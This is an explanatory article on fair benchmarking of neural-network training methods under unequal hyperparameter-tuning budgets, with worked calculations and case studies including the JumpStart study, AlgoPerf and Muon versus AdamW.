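# Comparing a new training method with a baseline when their hyperparameter budgets differ

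## What a comparison of two training methods measures

A training method is a procedure that turns an untrained neural network and a body of data into a working model. Stochastic gradient descent, for example, adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on a few examples. Adam, a popular successor, also scales the step for each weight by the recent history of its gradients. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) cites a 2021 list of well over a hundred methods, most of them less than seven years old at the time, and says that each came with a paper claiming significant benefits. To support such a claim, researchers train models with the new method and with an established one, the baseline, and compare the scores.

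A published comparison of two training methods measures each method together with the search that tuned it, not the method alone. Dahl and colleagues describe most training algorithms as templates that can't be run until someone chooses their settings, and different settings give very different results. They conclude that the procedure for choosing the settings is part of the method's definition.

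### Hyperparameters, configurations and trials

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training, unlike the weights, which the network learns from the data. Architecture hyperparameters set the network's shape, such as its depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of units in a layer). Training hyperparameters control how the network learns. The learning rate scales each update to the weights, weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute each update.

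A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values, such as 12 layers, width 512, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 0.1, and batch size 256. A trial is one training run of one configuration, ending in a score. The search space is the set of ranges that configurations are drawn from, together with the distribution used to draw them.

No formula gives the best configuration in advance, and the best value of one hyperparameter can depend on the others. For example, the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture, according to Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*. So researchers try different configurations and keep the best one.

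### Random search

A simple way to pick the trials is a grid, which contains every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, so four values for each of seven hyperparameters make 16,384 trials.

Random search instead draws each configuration at random from the search space. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) made the standard case for it in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. They observed that only a few hyperparameters matter much on any one problem, and that which ones matter varies from problem to problem. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a grid of nine trials tests three values of it, three times each, while nine random trials test nine values.

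Their experiments used a small neural network on eight image-classification data sets, with 256 random configurations for each. The learning rate ranged from 0.001 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, and the number of hidden units ranged from 18 to 1,024. Without image preprocessing, random searches of 8 trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials. When the search space also included ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better models than the smaller space had yielded.

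Random search is useful for comparing methods because its trials are independent draws from one distribution. A researcher can add trials later, or lose some to a failed machine, without invalidating the experiment. Bergstra and Bengio could also treat one experiment of 256 trials as 32 separate searches of 8 and see how much the best trial varied from search to search.

Adaptive searches give up independent draws in the hope of finding good configurations sooner. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language model proposes each configuration after seeing all the earlier ones and their scores. The search runs for at most 30 trials and stops early after five proposals in a row without a real improvement. Because each trial depends on the ones before it, the arithmetic of independent draws does not apply. Plain random search is still common. *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025),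 for example, describes a search of 100 random configurations, the same size as the baseline's search in the case worked through below.

### The best trial, and the data that pick it

A method's best trial is a better basis for comparison than its average trial, because the average depends heavily on the ranges the researcher chose to search. If the researcher extends the learning rate range to values at which training always collapses, the average falls although the method is the same. In practice, people also tune a method and use the best settings they find. Google's guide uses the term "nuisance hyperparameters" for settings that a researcher must optimize over to compare something else fairly. To compare two optimizers, it advises searching separately for each and then comparing their best trials.

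The search picks the winning trial for its score, so that score tends to overstate how well the model does on new examples. Researchers therefore hold back two sets of examples from training. They use the validation data to choose among trials and the test data only to estimate the chosen model's performance on new examples. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, describe the usual practice in language processing as training many versions of each model, picking the best of each on validation data, and comparing the picks on test data.

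Choosing on the test data defeats the purpose, and the reason is almost mechanical. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, write A(λ, D) for the accuracy of configuration λ on data set D. From one pool of random configurations they take λ_val, the best on validation data, and λ_test, the best on test data, and define the inflation as

A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test).

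This can never be negative, because λ_test is defined as the pool's maximum on the test data. They find that the inflation is real but often small.

A score from the validation data is inflated for the same reason. *When to Call an LLM* (2026), a paper on recognizing emotions in conversation, gives an example. Its untuned model had a weighted F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.5945 on the IEMOCAP data set. The best of 20 trials reached 0.6288 in the search. The same configuration scored 0.5980 on the test data after it was retrained on the full training data, so the gain fell from about 0.034 to 0.0035. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the validation and test examples may differ in difficulty. On MELD, another of the paper's data sets, the score did not drop. It was 0.5675 in the search and 0.5688 on the test data.

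### Why the best score rises with the number of trials

The best-of-n score is the highest validation score among n trials. Its expected value rises with n even if the method stays the same, and a simple calculation gives the size of the increase.

Suppose a method's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across its search space. One random trial scores 0.5 on average. The best of n independent trials is at most v only if every trial is at most v. Each trial has probability v of that, so the probability for all n is vⁿ. The density of the best score is the derivative, n·vⁿ⁻¹, and the mean best score is the integral of v·n·vⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1).

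Real scores are seldom spread evenly. The same reasoning holds for any other distribution with P(V ≤ v), the chance that a single trial scores at most v, in place of v. Dodge and colleagues use this to build an estimator for real trials. The table compares the even spread with a bell curve. It also gives 1 − 0.99ⁿ, Bergstra and Bengio's formula for the chance that n random trials include at least one from the best 1% of the search space.

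| Trials (n) | Expected best, scores even between 0 and 1 | Expected best, bell curve (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of a trial in the best 1% of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 10% |
| 25 | 0.962 | 1.97 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 63% |

Suppose two teams tune the same method over the same space, one with 25 trials and the other with 100. Each of the 125 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the best one comes from the larger search with probability 100/125. Ignoring ties, the second team will "beat" the first 80% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores, even though their methods are identical.

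How much a method gains from extra trials depends on how its scores are distributed across configurations. On the simplest of Bergstra and Bengio's data sets, ordinary handwritten digits, searches of 4 or 8 trials often reached the same maximum as much larger ones. On two harder sets, the best scores still varied considerably between searches of 16 or 32 trials. A gap of 75 trials can be harmless for a method that is easy to tune, but it can decide the comparison if good configurations occupy a small part of the search space.

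### Confounded comparisons

A comparison of training methods is confounded when something besides the method also differs, so that nobody can credit the gap in scores to the method. Dahl and colleagues recall a well-known example from image recognition. In 2019, Tan and Le presented a family of networks as a better model design, with higher accuracy at a fraction of the size. Two years later, Bello and colleagues showed that most of the gains credited to the architecture came from an improved training procedure. In a comparison of training methods, the reverse mistake is to credit the method with gains that came from another difference.

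Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the latest results from the AlgoPerf benchmark in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. They write that hyperparameter tuning and the joint design of optimizer and model are among the things that make it hard to tell how good an optimizer is. They point to a popular speed contest for small language models, in which an entry may change both the optimizer and the network.

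Differences in the number of trials and in the set of architectures tried are especially likely to confound a comparison between a tuned baseline and a new method. The number of trials matters because of the effect just calculated, and the architectures matter because a network that suits one method may not suit the other.

The last is selection noise, the luck in the selected score. Two training runs of the same configuration with different seeds (the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data) will get different scores. For example, every configuration in a search might be equally good, with scores that scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of half a point. By the bell-curve column of the table, the best of 100 will then look about 1.25 points better than it is, and the best of 25 about 1 point better. Running the winner again with new seeds removes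 most of this error, but the score from the search includes it.

The standard advice is to treat both methods alike. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, ask for identical tuning budgets and the same search decisions across all methods, including baselines. This is clear when every run uses the same amount of compute. When one method's runs use several times as much compute as the other's, identical budgets could mean the same number of trials or the same total compute, which are very different budgets.

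### The running case

A team has tuned its baseline well, with a random search of 100 trials over architecture and training hyperparameters together. It now has a new training method that needs four times as much compute per run. Recent methods often do more computation at each step in return for a better step. In the AlgoPerf results, entries such as DiLoCo and one version of Muon scored slightly better when Kasimbeg and colleagues counted steps than when they counted time.

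The team gives the new method 25 trials. Each uses as much compute as four baseline trials, so the search uses the same total compute as the baseline's 100 trials. The team tries the new method only on the architectures from the baseline's ten best trials, with random training hyperparameters and two or three trials per architecture. It then compares the best of the 25 trials with the best of the baseline's 100.

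Limited compute is the simplest reason for tuning the two methods unequally. Giving the new method 100 trials, like the baseline, would take as much compute as 400 baseline runs and raise the total for the comparison from 200 baseline runs to 500. Equal tuning takes a lot of compute even when a run takes the same amount for both methods. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 50 to 100 trials per optimizer on each data set and about 1,400 GPU-hours in all, although each trial ran for only a fifth of the full training length. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses 200 trials for every pairing of algorithm and data set, and acknowledges that many evaluations don't have the compute for that many.

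The team's other reason, to hold the architecture constant, is reasonable. AlgoPerf also fixes the network for each task, so that no entry can win by changing it. But a benchmark fixes its networks before any entrant has run, and even then the choice can favor some methods. Dahl and colleagues observe that Adam can be expected to do especially well on architectures that people designed while training with Adam. In the running case, the ten architectures were chosen using the baseline's own scores, which favors the baseline. Google's guide warns that every hyperparameter a researcher fixes adds a caveat to the conclusion, and that the caveat matters more when the hyperparameter interacts strongly with what is being tested.

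The design could favor either method. The new method gets fewer trials, and the baseline's winning score probably contains more luck. But the new method also starts from ten architectures selected using 100 baseline trials, a benefit called inherited tuning, which its own budget of 25 trials does not include. Whether restricting the new method to these architectures helps or hurts it on balance depends on how much the two methods agree about which architectures are good, and the team has run no trials that could show this.

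## How unequal tuning changes which method wins

Researchers who publish a new method have usually tuned it more than the baseline. In the running case, the baseline gets more tuning, with 100 trials to the new method's 25. Either imbalance can change which method wins. Most of the evidence concerns poorly tuned baselines, because anyone who doubts a published baseline can tune it again and see whether the ranking changes.

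### Baselines that improved with more tuning

An early example comes from recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film or product. New methods had reported steady progress for five years on MovieLens 10M, a standard set of film ratings. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) reran older methods on the same data. One was Bayesian matrix factorization, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating by combining the two lists. Earlier papers reported an error of 0.8197 for it, one of the worst results on the benchmark. When Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully, its error fell to 0.7633, slightly below the 0.7634 of the best newer method.

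Significance tests had not caught the problem. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the badly run baseline, whose error was about 0.056 too high. The standard deviation measures how much results vary within one setup, and a bad setup can still give consistent results. Rendle and colleagues acknowledged that the newer methods might improve with more careful tuning, so their reruns discredit the old ranking but don't establish a new one.

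*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared an ordinary network, trained on the standard cross-entropy loss, with eight published methods for classifying images from small training sets. On each of six data sets, the ordinary network and the specialized methods each got their own search of 100 or 250 trials, followed by ten final runs. The ordinary network averaged 67.90% accuracy and beat every specialized method except Harmonic Networks, which averaged 68.70%.

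The original papers had reported much weaker baselines. With 50 training images per class from ImageNet, one paper reported 26.39% accuracy for its baseline, while Brigato and colleagues reached 44.97% with the same type of network and number of images. When they reran the specialized methods, the scores changed much less. In the three cases with similar setups, two scores were within about 2 points of the published ones and one was about 5 points higher. This suggests that the original authors had tuned their own methods and left the baselines near default settings. Brigato and colleagues' design may still have helped the baseline a little, because they used preliminary experiments with it to set the number of trials and the length of training for every method.

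Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, reevaluated 24 models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. They ran more than 7,000 experiments on two data sets, each prepared in two ways, or about 73 experiments per model on each of the four versions. For four of the models, they compared the original papers' hyperparameters with retuned ones on the same data. The scores below are AUC percentages, the chance that a model ranks a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. Companies in this field consider a gain of 0.1 points practically significant.

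| Model | Criteo data, original settings | Criteo data, retuned | Avazu data, original settings | Avazu data, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt+ | 80.92 | 81.34 | 79.13 | 79.53 |
| FiGNN | 80.89 | 81.41 | 78.93 | 79.44 |
| FiBiNET | 80.88 | 81.34 | 79.37 | 80.03 |
| AFN+ | 80.84 | 81.34 | 79.39 | 79.65 |

Retuning gained 0.26 to 0.66 points, more than most of the gaps between models. On the Avazu data, AFN+ led FiBiNET by 0.02 points with the original settings and trailed it by 0.38 after retuning. Across all 24 models, the leaders ended up closer together than their papers had suggested. However, Zhu and colleagues didn't equalize the budgets. In one setting, they ran 544 experiments for DCN and 8 for LorentzFM. DCN gained little from the extra runs, since it tied with FiGNN, which got 40.

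Some recent papers still have the same problem. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes an early version of its benchmark in which a new method was 41 points ahead on three audio data sets. The lead disappeared once the baselines included XGBoost, a decision-tree method, tuned with 50 trials on the same inputs. This changed the type of baseline as well as its tuning, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

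Even a slight advantage in tuning can change how models rank. When Fregonara and colleagues chose hyperparameters on the test data instead of the validation data, 18 of 40 models changed rank, although none did on CIFAR-10, an easy image dataset.

In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned one baseline on a large collection of physics simulations. The baseline was a Fourier neural operator, a network that learns to predict the next state of a physical system. The collection's creators had published baseline scores as examples, with little or no tuning, but later papers used them as serious benchmarks. Pincha and colleagues tried tens of configurations per data set, kept the original limit of 12 hours per run, and gave the network less input than the published baselines had received. The retuned network's error was lower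 than that of both published neural operators on 15 of 17 tasks. Compared with the published error for the same type of network, it was 4.6 times lower on the median task and more than 75 times lower on one task.

Their results also show how tuning only one method can make that method win. On five tasks, the tuned operator overtook a convolutional network, an older design that had the best published score. Nobody had retuned the convolutional networks, so this is weak evidence about which design is better, and Pincha and colleagues warn against concluding that the operator is. They also trained each selected configuration only once, which makes the smaller gaps unreliable.

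### The JumpStart study

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compares ten algorithms for offline policy learning, in which a program learns to control a robot or play a game from recorded examples, without practicing. Nabil Omi and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft tuned every algorithm, training 162,864 policies (control programs) on 114 data sets. Half of the data sets involve continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, and half come from Atari video games. Five of the algorithms ran on both halves, and the other five ran only on continuous control. Most pairings of algorithm and data set got about 200 trials, and the study took nearly a million GPU-hours.

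A score of 0 means a policy does as well as random actions, and 1 means it matches the policy or person that produced the examples. To combine scores across data sets, Omi and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from 1.

The first runs used the original code with the recommended hyperparameters, or the closest available ones, on three seeds. In these runs, the algorithm BCQ beat another algorithm, IQL. Both estimate how good each action is while avoiding actions that the examples don't cover. After tuning, IQL overtook BCQ on both summary measures across the 49 data sets common to the two sets of runs.

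Differences in implementation may explain part of this reversal, because the tuned versions of IQL and BCQ also used different code, from a common library. In another of the study's comparisons, which kept the library the same, six algorithms on 25 environments had an interquartile mean of 0.47 with the library's default settings and 0.93 after full tuning. Tuning improved scores substantially, but this comparison doesn't show how often it changed the order of the algorithms.

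Tuning also helped simple methods. Behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions, often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it ranked around the middle in continuous control, and a version that first filters out the worse examples ranked first on Atari.

### Scores settle before rankings do

Omi and colleagues then asked how many trials a comparison needs. They checked how quickly smaller searches approached the full search's best scores and its ranking of the algorithms. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.6 means that 9 pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings.

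In continuous control, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking approached its final order more slowly. This is plausible because the leading algorithms had similar scores, so a small late gain could still move one past another. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

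Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, which may be enough to find a good policy but not to rank two similar methods. Their reference also comes from only 200 trials, and a search with 1,000 might have produced a different order.

### More configurations or more seeds

A team with a few runs left can try new configurations or repeat old ones with new seeds. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of 731 pairings of algorithm and data set, and in 83% after they removed outlying configurations. So early in a search, a team usually learns more from a new configuration than from a repeat.

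If the team in the running case spends its 25 runs on five configurations with five seeds each, the chance that at least one lies in the best 10% of the search space is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 25 different configurations, it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. The first plan measures each configuration more precisely but will probably miss the best 10%.

Among the best 25% of configurations, however, scores varied about as much across configurations as across seeds. Each configuration ran only once in the search, so the spread across configurations includes seed noise, and much of the difference between the top configurations may be luck. Once a search has found a group of good configurations, it is better to rerun a few of them with new seeds than to trust their ranking from single runs. In the running case, the baseline's ten best trials are the top tenth of its search, so some of their architectures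 may rank that high only because of a lucky seed.

Omi and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each algorithm on the average of its top 25% of configurations instead of its single best trial. As a check, they retrained the 95th-percentile configuration from each search with five new seeds. The two rankings agreed well on continuous control, with a τ of 0.94 on the interquartile mean and 0.83 on the optimality gap. An average over many good trials depends less on luck than the single best result does, but it favors methods that are easy to tune, which may not be what a team wants to measure.

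### When the new method gets too few trials

A new method with a small budget can lose to a baseline that it would beat with more trials. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that the baseline's scores are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.95, and the new method's between 0 and 1. The expected best score after n trials is 0.7 + 0.25·n/(n+1) for the baseline and n/(n+1) for the new method. With equal budgets, the baseline leads until both methods have 14 trials, where they tie, and the new method leads after that. If the baseline gets 100 trials, its expected best is about 0.948. The new method loses to that with 10 trials, at 0.909, and wins with 25, at 0.962.

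The ranking of real optimizers also changes with the tuning budget. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 configurations of each of four training algorithms on AlgoPerf's nine tasks. They scored each run by how fast it reached a target, giving 0 to runs that would need more than twice the allowed time. For each smaller budget, they drew that many trials at random from the 100, repeated this 500 times, and averaged the best scores.

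With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the highest expected score. Only 1% of its configurations failed, meaning they averaged 0.20 or less across the tasks, compared with 70% for NAdamW, a variant of Adam, and 71% for Muon. NAdamW and Muon both overtook DiLoCo as the budget grew. When Kasimbeg and colleagues took the best of the 100 configurations separately for each task, Muon averaged 1.97, the highest of the four algorithms, and DiLoCo averaged 1.28. A team that stopped at five trials could have rejected Muon.

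The fourth algorithm, AdEMAMix, has seven hyperparameters to tune and failed with 85% of its configurations. If trials are independent, the chance that five trials all fail is 0.85⁵, or 44%. With 25 trials it falls to about 2%. Searching narrower ranges around good values would lower these failure rates. But researchers usually learn where the good values are from earlier trials, which may not exist for a new method.

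One remedy is to report each method's score at every tuning budget instead of at one, so that readers can see at which budgets the ranking of two methods changes. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this for offline policy learning, using results already collected to simulate the tuning.

### Whether a tuned ranking carries over

The retuning studies show that reversals happen, but we can't infer from them how often. Rendle, Pincha and their colleagues chose baselines they already had reason to doubt, and a paper that retuned a baseline and found no change would attract less interest. Most of these studies also compare model designs or whole algorithms, so their figures don't directly measure the size of the error in a comparison of two optimizers.

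A careful ranking on one group of data sets also doesn't guarantee the same ranking on another. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 57 continuous-control data sets and checked whether the overall winner, ACT, still came first. A different algorithm came first on both summary measures in 24.7% of the subsets with 10 data sets and 15.45% of those with 20. They also grouped the data sets by where the examples came from, such as human operators, scripted controllers or trained policies. The average τ between the groups' rankings was about 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. All of these rankings used about 200 trials per pairing, so more tuning would probably not have removed the disagreement.

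Good hyperparameter values carry over somewhat better than rankings do. Omi and colleagues built default settings from the median values of the best 10% of trials on other environments. On held-out environments, these defaults raised the interquartile mean from 0.47 to 0.70, about half of the gain from full tuning. The most important hyperparameters often changed from one data set to the next, which limits how well any fixed setting can perform.

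Carrying settings from small models to large ones is also risky. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. It tests the same nine configurations on several sizes of Qwen3. The configurations' rankings agreed between the two smallest sizes (rank correlation 0.70) and among the sizes from 4 to 14 billion parameters (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the small and large groups was negative (−0.72 to −0.13), so the configurations that did best on the small models tended to do worse on the large ones.

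## Choosing the unit of budget and dividing it

"The same tuning budget" can mean the same number of trials, the same compute or the same amount of time. These are equivalent only when every run uses the same compute and takes the same time. The right choice depends on the claim a team wants to make.

The tuning budget is also separate from the training budget, which limits the steps, examples or time a single run may use. In the running example, both searches use the same total compute, but the new method's winning run uses four times as much as the baseline's.

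### What each rule holds equal

The table lists five rules and the claim that a win under each one supports. One unit is the compute of one baseline run.

| What is equal | Claim that a win supports | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | The new method gives better models after the same number of tries, whatever they cost | 100 trials each, for 100 and 400 units |
| Tuning compute | It gives better models to someone with a fixed amount of compute for tuning | 100 and 25 trials, for 100 units each |
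| Wall-clock time | It gives better models by a deadline, on particular hardware | Depends on how many runs the team can do at once |
| Thoroughness: tuning each method until it stops improving | It is better when both methods are at their best | Unknown in advance |
| No tuning: default settings | It is better for people who won't tune | 1 trial each, for 1 and 4 units |

Trials are easy to count, and the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Equal trials make sense when tuning is a small part of the total computation, as when a company tunes a model once and then uses it for years. In *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting*, Koster and Sigrist (2026) compared search algorithms by giving each one 135 trials. They didn't record detailed run times, so their results show which search did best per trial but not per hour. Hyperband stops weak trials early, so its trials have no fixed size,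 and they matched it to the others by the number of trees built instead.

Giving two methods the same number of trials doesn't make their searches equally thorough. In *ExaTune* (2026), 100 trials cover 2.06% of each of the two smallest grids, which have 4,862 configurations each, and 0.09% of the largest, which has 112,320. These percentages overstate the difference somewhat, since 100 random trials have about a 63% chance of hitting the best 1% of any of these grids. But if a method's extra hyperparameters leave good configurations in a smaller share of its search space, the same 100 trials are less likely to find one.

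Equal compute suits a claim about what people can get from the hardware they have, but it doesn't settle what to count. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine search methods 24 hours of GPU time each to tune a small language model. A normal trial took five minutes, but a trial that ran out of memory crashed in under 30 seconds, so the number of trials per search ranged from about 289 to 629. Random search averaged 568 trials, of which 56% crashed and about 250 finished. TPE, an adaptive method that steers new trials toward regions that scored well, averaged 317 trials, of which 11% crashed and about 280 finished. TPE completed more trials than random search despite starting far fewer, and it found a better model.

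Several of the methods used a language model to propose configurations, and Ferreira and colleagues did not count the time it spent generating proposals toward the 24 hours. This is reasonable for comparing the quality of the proposals, but it understates what those methods would cost to run.

Wall-clock time matters most to someone with a deadline, but it depends on the hardware and on how many runs can go in parallel. Suppose each method gets 100 machine-hours, enough for 100 one-hour runs of the baseline or 25 four-hour runs of the new method. With 25 machines, either search takes four hours. With 100 machines, the baseline's search takes one hour, but the new method's still takes four. Eimer and colleagues note that other measures of time are incomplete too. For example, processor time leaves out the load that a system puts on the disk.

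Equal time limits can also produce searches of very different sizes. In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) tuned models on 94 biomedical data sets. Each search could try up to 100 configurations and run for up to six hours, or two hours per fold under cross-validation. They describe the limits as "equal wall-clock allowances, not equally exhaustive searches." CatBoost, a fast decision-tree method, got through all 100 configurations on at least three quarters of the data sets, while TabM, a neural network, attempted fewer than 24 on about a quarter of them. TabM still had the third-best average rank, though it might have ranked higher with more trials.

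Tuning each method until it stops improving is the best way to rule out the budget as the explanation for a gap, but it can take a lot of compute. Koster and Sigrist found that accurate tuning of tree-boosting typically took more than 100 trials. It's also hard to say when a method has stopped improving. In a random search, the best of 200 trials is equally likely to be in the first 100 or the second, so a team that doubles a 100-trial search has a 50% chance of finding a new best. The improvements get smaller but don't end, so the team needs to decide in advance what gain is too small to matter.

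Some validation improvements found late in a search don't carry over to test data. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues compared the configuration chosen after 25 attempts with the one chosen after 100. In 497 of 1,882 pairings of model and data set (26%), the later choice was better on validation data but worse on test data. With 200 attempts, the share was 29%.

A comparison at default settings shows how well each method performs without tuning by the user. It can heavily favor methods that gain little from tuning, such as TabPFN v2.5, a model already trained on artificial tables. Tuning improved the test score of TabPFN v2.5 on only 42.5% of the biomedical data sets and hurt it on 46%, while it improved the score of XGBoost on 84%. If the new method's developers chose its defaults after many trials on similar tasks, the method also benefits from that search, but an "untuned" comparison doesn't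 count those trials in the budget.

### What the running case costs

Each search in the running example uses 100 units, but the new method's search has only a quarter as many trials as the baseline's. If both methods' scores followed the same bell curve, the new method's best trial would average 0.54 standard deviations below the baseline's best. This penalty is fair if the question is which method gives a better model for 100 units of tuning, because anyone with that budget would face it, but it's misleading if the question is which method is better after thorough tuning.

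The restricted search makes the compute budgets less equal than they look. The new method starts from architectures that the baseline's search found, so its result depends on 200 units of compute, 100 of its own and 100 from the baseline's search, compared with 100 for the baseline.

Whether the inherited trials should count toward the new method's budget depends on who would use the method. A team that already has a well-tuned baseline has used the first 100 units and needs only another 100 to switch. A team starting from nothing would need all 200. For that team, a fair comparison gives the baseline 200 trials as well. This takes another 100 units and, on the bell curve, raises the baseline's expected best from 2.51 to 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Letting the new method choose from all the architectures solves the problem with less compute, because the method then inherits nothing.

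Neither fix addresses the compute used by a single run. If the team wants to claim that the new method makes better use of compute, it should also let the baseline train for longer. For example, 25 baseline trials at four times the usual length would use 100 units of compute, matching the new method in number of trials, total compute and compute per run. The team would have to stretch the learning rate schedule to fit the longer runs, and the baseline might not gain much from them. If the longer runs closed the gap, the new method's advantage would come from its extra compute.

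### Muon and AdamW under different budgets

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, at equal data, equal time and several tuning budgets. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Muon takes a running average of the gradients for a whole weight matrix and adjusts it through repeated matrix multiplications so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. These multiplications make each step slower. Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers, and AdamW updates everything else, which was more than half of the weights in the language models.

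Akhtar and colleagues trained two small language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million weights, on web text. They also trained an image classifier with 2.7 million weights on two versions of CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. One version had the same number of images in every class, and in the other the largest class had about 100 times as many as the smallest.

On each of these four workloads, both optimizers got 23 configurations. Twelve came from an initial grid, six extended its range, and five were a final check on extreme values. These trials used one seed and ran for a fifth of the full length. Akhtar and colleagues chose each optimizer's configuration with the lowest validation loss, averaged over the run, and trained it at full length with five new seeds. For each seed, the Muon and AdamW runs had matched initial weights and the same data order, so luck in those choices affected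 both.

The table shows how much lower Muon's loss was than AdamW's. Negative numbers mean that AdamW did better.

| Workload | Average validation loss, equal data | Average validation loss, equal time | Test loss after full run | Muon's speed compared with AdamW's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | 3.25% | −6.96% | 4.77% | 38% |
| Larger language model | 4.46% | −3.38% | 7.01% | 47% |
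| Images, balanced classes | 16.98% | 19.68% | 11.52% | 34% |
| Images, unbalanced classes | 22.44% | 22.31% | 26.03% | 41% |

At equal data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs across the four workloads. At equal time, AdamW won on both language models. Muon's optimizer step took 56% to 70% of its training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW, and Muon's gain per example on the language models was too small to make up for the extra time.

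The equal-time result on language probably understates Muon. The comparison ended when AdamW, the faster optimizer, finished, and by then Muon had processed less than half of its data. Muon's learning rate was scheduled to fall gradually over the full run and was still above half of its peak. A Muon run planned for AdamW's training time might have done better. For the larger language model, the loss at the end of the comparison was only 0.73% better with AdamW, and the 95% interval ran from 1.60% in AdamW's favor to 0.22% in Muon's.

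Muon's 26% advantage in test loss on the unbalanced image set is hard to interpret for a different reason. AdamW's loss was 5.77, higher than the 4.61 a model would score by giving all 100 classes the same probability. It was that high because AdamW's model gave high probability to wrong classes on many images. Accuracy is a better guide here, and Muon's was 7.39 percentage points higher.

All these results also depend on the tuning budget. Akhtar and colleagues simulated smaller budgets by shuffling the 23 configurations 10,000 times and taking the best of the first few. They measured regret, the percentage by which that configuration's loss exceeds the lowest loss among all 23 for the same optimizer. With one random configuration, the expected regret was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. It fell to 1.69% and 0.42% with five configurations, and to 0.67% and 0.09% with ten.

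A rough calculation suggests that this could change the winner. At equal data, Muon led by 3.25% and 4.46% on the two language models. With one random configuration each, the difference in regret would put Muon about 2% and 1% behind. With five each, Muon would be about 2% and 3% ahead. The exact numbers aren't reliable because the calculation takes the average regret from short tuning runs on all four workloads and applies it to each language model.

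Both optimizers got 23 configurations, but Muon's runs took two to three times as long, so Muon got more compute. In the time AdamW needed for 23 trials, Muon could have run about 8 to 11. Limiting Muon to that many trials would probably not have changed the equal-data result, since its expected regret after ten trials is well under 1%.

Akhtar and colleagues warn that equal numbers of configurations don't equalize coverage of the search space or tuning time. Muon has its own learning rate, weight decay and momentum, plus a separate learning rate for the weights that AdamW handles. They chose the search ranges for each optimizer, partly in response to earlier results, and different ranges could change which optimizer has the higher regret. Their figures describe these two sets of 23 configurations, not how easy the optimizers are to tune in general. They chose the winners from runs with a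 single seed and didn't check whether the same configurations would have won with another seed.

### When a time limit means different things

Software that automatically searches for a good model often takes a time limit, and researchers compare such systems by giving them all the same limit. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, showed how this can go wrong with their own system, Orcetra. They had compared it with two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 data sets with a limit of 60 seconds. Orcetra got the best score on 57.1% of them, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest.

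Under the same limit, the median running time was 120 seconds for Orcetra, 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Orcetra checked the clock before starting each model but never interrupted one, so a slow model that began at 59 seconds ran to the end. Orcetra went over the limit on 78% of the data sets and took more than twice the allowed time on half. The machine was overloaded because four data sets ran at once and every model tried to use all the processor cores. The overload mostly led AutoGluon and FLAML to try fewer models, but it made Orcetra run longer.

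Orcetra also chose its winner on the test data, reporting the best test score among all its models, while the other two competitors chose on training data and used the test set once. Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation this causes, but here only Orcetra benefited from it.

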